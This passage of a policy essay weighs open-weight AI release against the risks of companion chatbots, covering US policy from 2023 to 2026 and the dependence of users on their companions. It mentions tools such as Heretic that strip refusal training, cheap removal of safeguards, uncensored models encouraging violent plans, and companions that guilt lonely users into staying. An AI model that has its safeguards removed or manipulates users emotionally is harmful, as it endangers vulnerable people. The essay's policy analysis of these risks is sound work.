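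A government could preserve some of this work by requiring developers to give vetted researchers access to weights that the public can't download. But someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a developer with that power might turn away its critics. A student with an unusual idea and no institutional backing probably wouldn't get access either.

Open weights also help small companies compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, far more than a five-person company making companion chatbots could afford. Without open models, that company would have to rent access to a model from a developer that could change its prices or rules. The benefit is limited because a few firms still dominate the supply of chips and computing power. NTIA warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than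 it is.

More competition has mixed effects on users' safety. It allows a careful builder to offer a gentler companion chatbot than the large companies do, but it also allows thousands of careless builders to enter the market.

Open weights also spread the power to decide what a chatbot may say. The developer of a closed model can forbid erotic fiction for all adult users, while users of an open model can change that rule. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the program Heretic, told NPR that a few companies' control over acceptable content produces a "stifling intellectual climate", as WYSU reported. He also argued that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. This is a serious argument about political speech and research, but it is less persuasive as a defence of an app company that removes protections its customers don't know about.

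### Keeping a companion when the company changes it

Open weights also let companion users keep a copy of a model that a company might change or withdraw, a benefit that policy debates rarely mention. Users of Replika and GPT-4o had no such copy, so they had to persuade the company to reverse its decision. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users complained that their companions had become cold or unfamiliar. The following month Luka let people who had joined before the change return to the earlier version. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after the #keep4o protests, but later withdrew it.

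A downloaded model will continue to work even if the company that released it goes bankrupt or changes its rules. François and colleagues count this stability as an advantage for builders.

A company's use of an open model does not give its users the same security. A companion's character comes from the original weights, the company's fine-tuning, the persona instructions and the stored memories. A Character.AI user could download a Llama or DeepSeek model and still be unable to recreate a favourite character without the other parts, which the company holds, or close substitutes for them.

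Lawmakers could also protect continuity by requiring companies to give several months' notice before withdrawing a companion and to let users export their conversations and persona instructions. Such rules would help even people who can't run a model at home. They would not fully replace open weights, because an exported personality may seem quite different on another model.

Keeping a companion available can also prolong a user's dependence on it, but suddenly removing it seems an unwise remedy, especially as nobody has tested whether that works. A lasting companion therefore benefits many users but may harm a smaller group that is hard to identify.

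### Three positions on release

The most permissive position in mainstream policy is to let developers release weights freely and to regulate the products built with them. On July 24, 2026, 32 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, urged US policymakers to avoid premature limits on open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that nobody can recall released weights, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. More than 270 organisations had signed by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

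Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face hosts them. Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest. Masnick (2026) reported on the news site Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention, and that Anthropic, which had released no open-weight models, did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued that the limits it wanted would remove what makes open models useful.

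Some supporters of open release want to protect it by law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, a term that usually means protection from liability for people who meet set conditions. The effect on companion chatbots would depend heavily on those conditions, including who qualifies. A safe harbor for model developers would change little if app companies remained liable, but one that also covered app companies could remove much of the protection that product liability offers.

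A middle position is to make release depend on tests, or to release in stages. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, recommends that developers evaluate a model's potential for harm before release. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer offers partial access first, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to release the weights. Their paper has co-authors from Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety, so people at organisations with different views on openness are interested in these methods.

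A useful test for companion chatbots would have to include the changes builders are likely to make. A developer could give its model a jealous, adoring persona, fine-tune a copy for warmth, and then run long conversations with simulated users. To estimate marginal risk, it could compare the results with those from models already available. During a staged release, it could also study how long real users talk to the model and whether they try to stop. These measures would cost little compared with training a large model and would produce evidence that nobody has now. But a good result would not prevent a builder from later making the model more manipulative in a way the developer had not tried.

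The most restrictive of the three positions would block the release of models above some capability threshold. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models could be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Governments could set such a threshold by testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A companion chatbot built on a nine-billion-weight model would fall well below such a threshold, but it could still make a lonely person feel guilty for leaving, which requires neither ability. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover most of the small models that researchers, schools and businesses use.

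Any American licensing system would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could enforce a ban on open weights at all.

For companion chatbots, product rules combined with testing before release seem better supported than a threshold. Product rules deal directly with age checks, crisis referrals and attempts to keep people talking. Their main weakness is self-hosting, but a threshold would also do little about self-hosting as long as the small models already in circulation remain good enough.

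### US policy since 2024

US policy has moved from monitoring open models to promoting them, and more recently to concern about who makes them. President Biden requested a report on open weights in his October 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. It considered restricting the most capable open models, monitoring them, or promoting openness, and recommended monitoring. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions but also could not rule them out for the future.

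NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for action and track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It also said that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had built or released a dangerous model, when a restriction would be less useful.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which left the decision to release weights "fundamentally up to the developer". The administration praised open models for helping start-ups, academic research and organisations with sensitive data, and asked NTIA, which had recommended monitoring a year earlier, to help smaller businesses adopt them. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China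 concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

By July 2026, according to Masnick, the administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and the industry letter responded to that possibility. Congress, meanwhile, focused on competition with China. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

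In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The chairmen compared these models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei, which Congress later paid to remove. They warned that someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also wrote that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, none of which sells AI companions.

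### Where emotional dependence fits in this debate

Emotional dependence has played almost no part in these decisions. NTIA's chapter on societal risks covers sexual images, political deepfakes, disinformation and discrimination, but not attachment to chatbots. Its report mentions loneliness elsewhere, as one harm that early supporters of the World Wide Web failed to foresee. The signatories of the industry letter wrote about "dependence" on a single provider, and the House chairmen wrote about dependence on Chinese technology. The House Select Committee on China also used "addicted" to describe companies in the title of its announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

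Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that he found it jarring to see open-weight models with their refusals removed encourage violent plans in a cheerful tone. He worried about how such a model might affect someone with no other social connection. His concern was mainly about violence, but a companion chatbot that agrees with everything could also encourage self-harm or withdrawal from friends.

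The imbalance is understandable. A successful biological attack could kill many people who never used the model, while a companion chatbot mainly affects its user. Governments also have long experience controlling weapons and foreign technology, but very little regulating products that people become emotionally attached to. But as a result, policymakers have paid little attention to companions when debating whether to restrict weights, and the laws that states have written on companions mostly don't address the issue.

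One of the House committees' recommendations could help with both. Under the heading "Know What Is Running", they call for better knowledge of where Chinese models are in use. If lawmakers extended that idea by requiring companion apps to disclose their underlying models and any removal of refusal training, researchers could compare open and closed companions directly. Lin and colleagues could not identify the models behind most of the uncensored services they examined. A disclosure rule would make the marginal risk of commercial companions much easier to measure without requiring anyone to stop releasing weights, though it would not reveal what people run at home.
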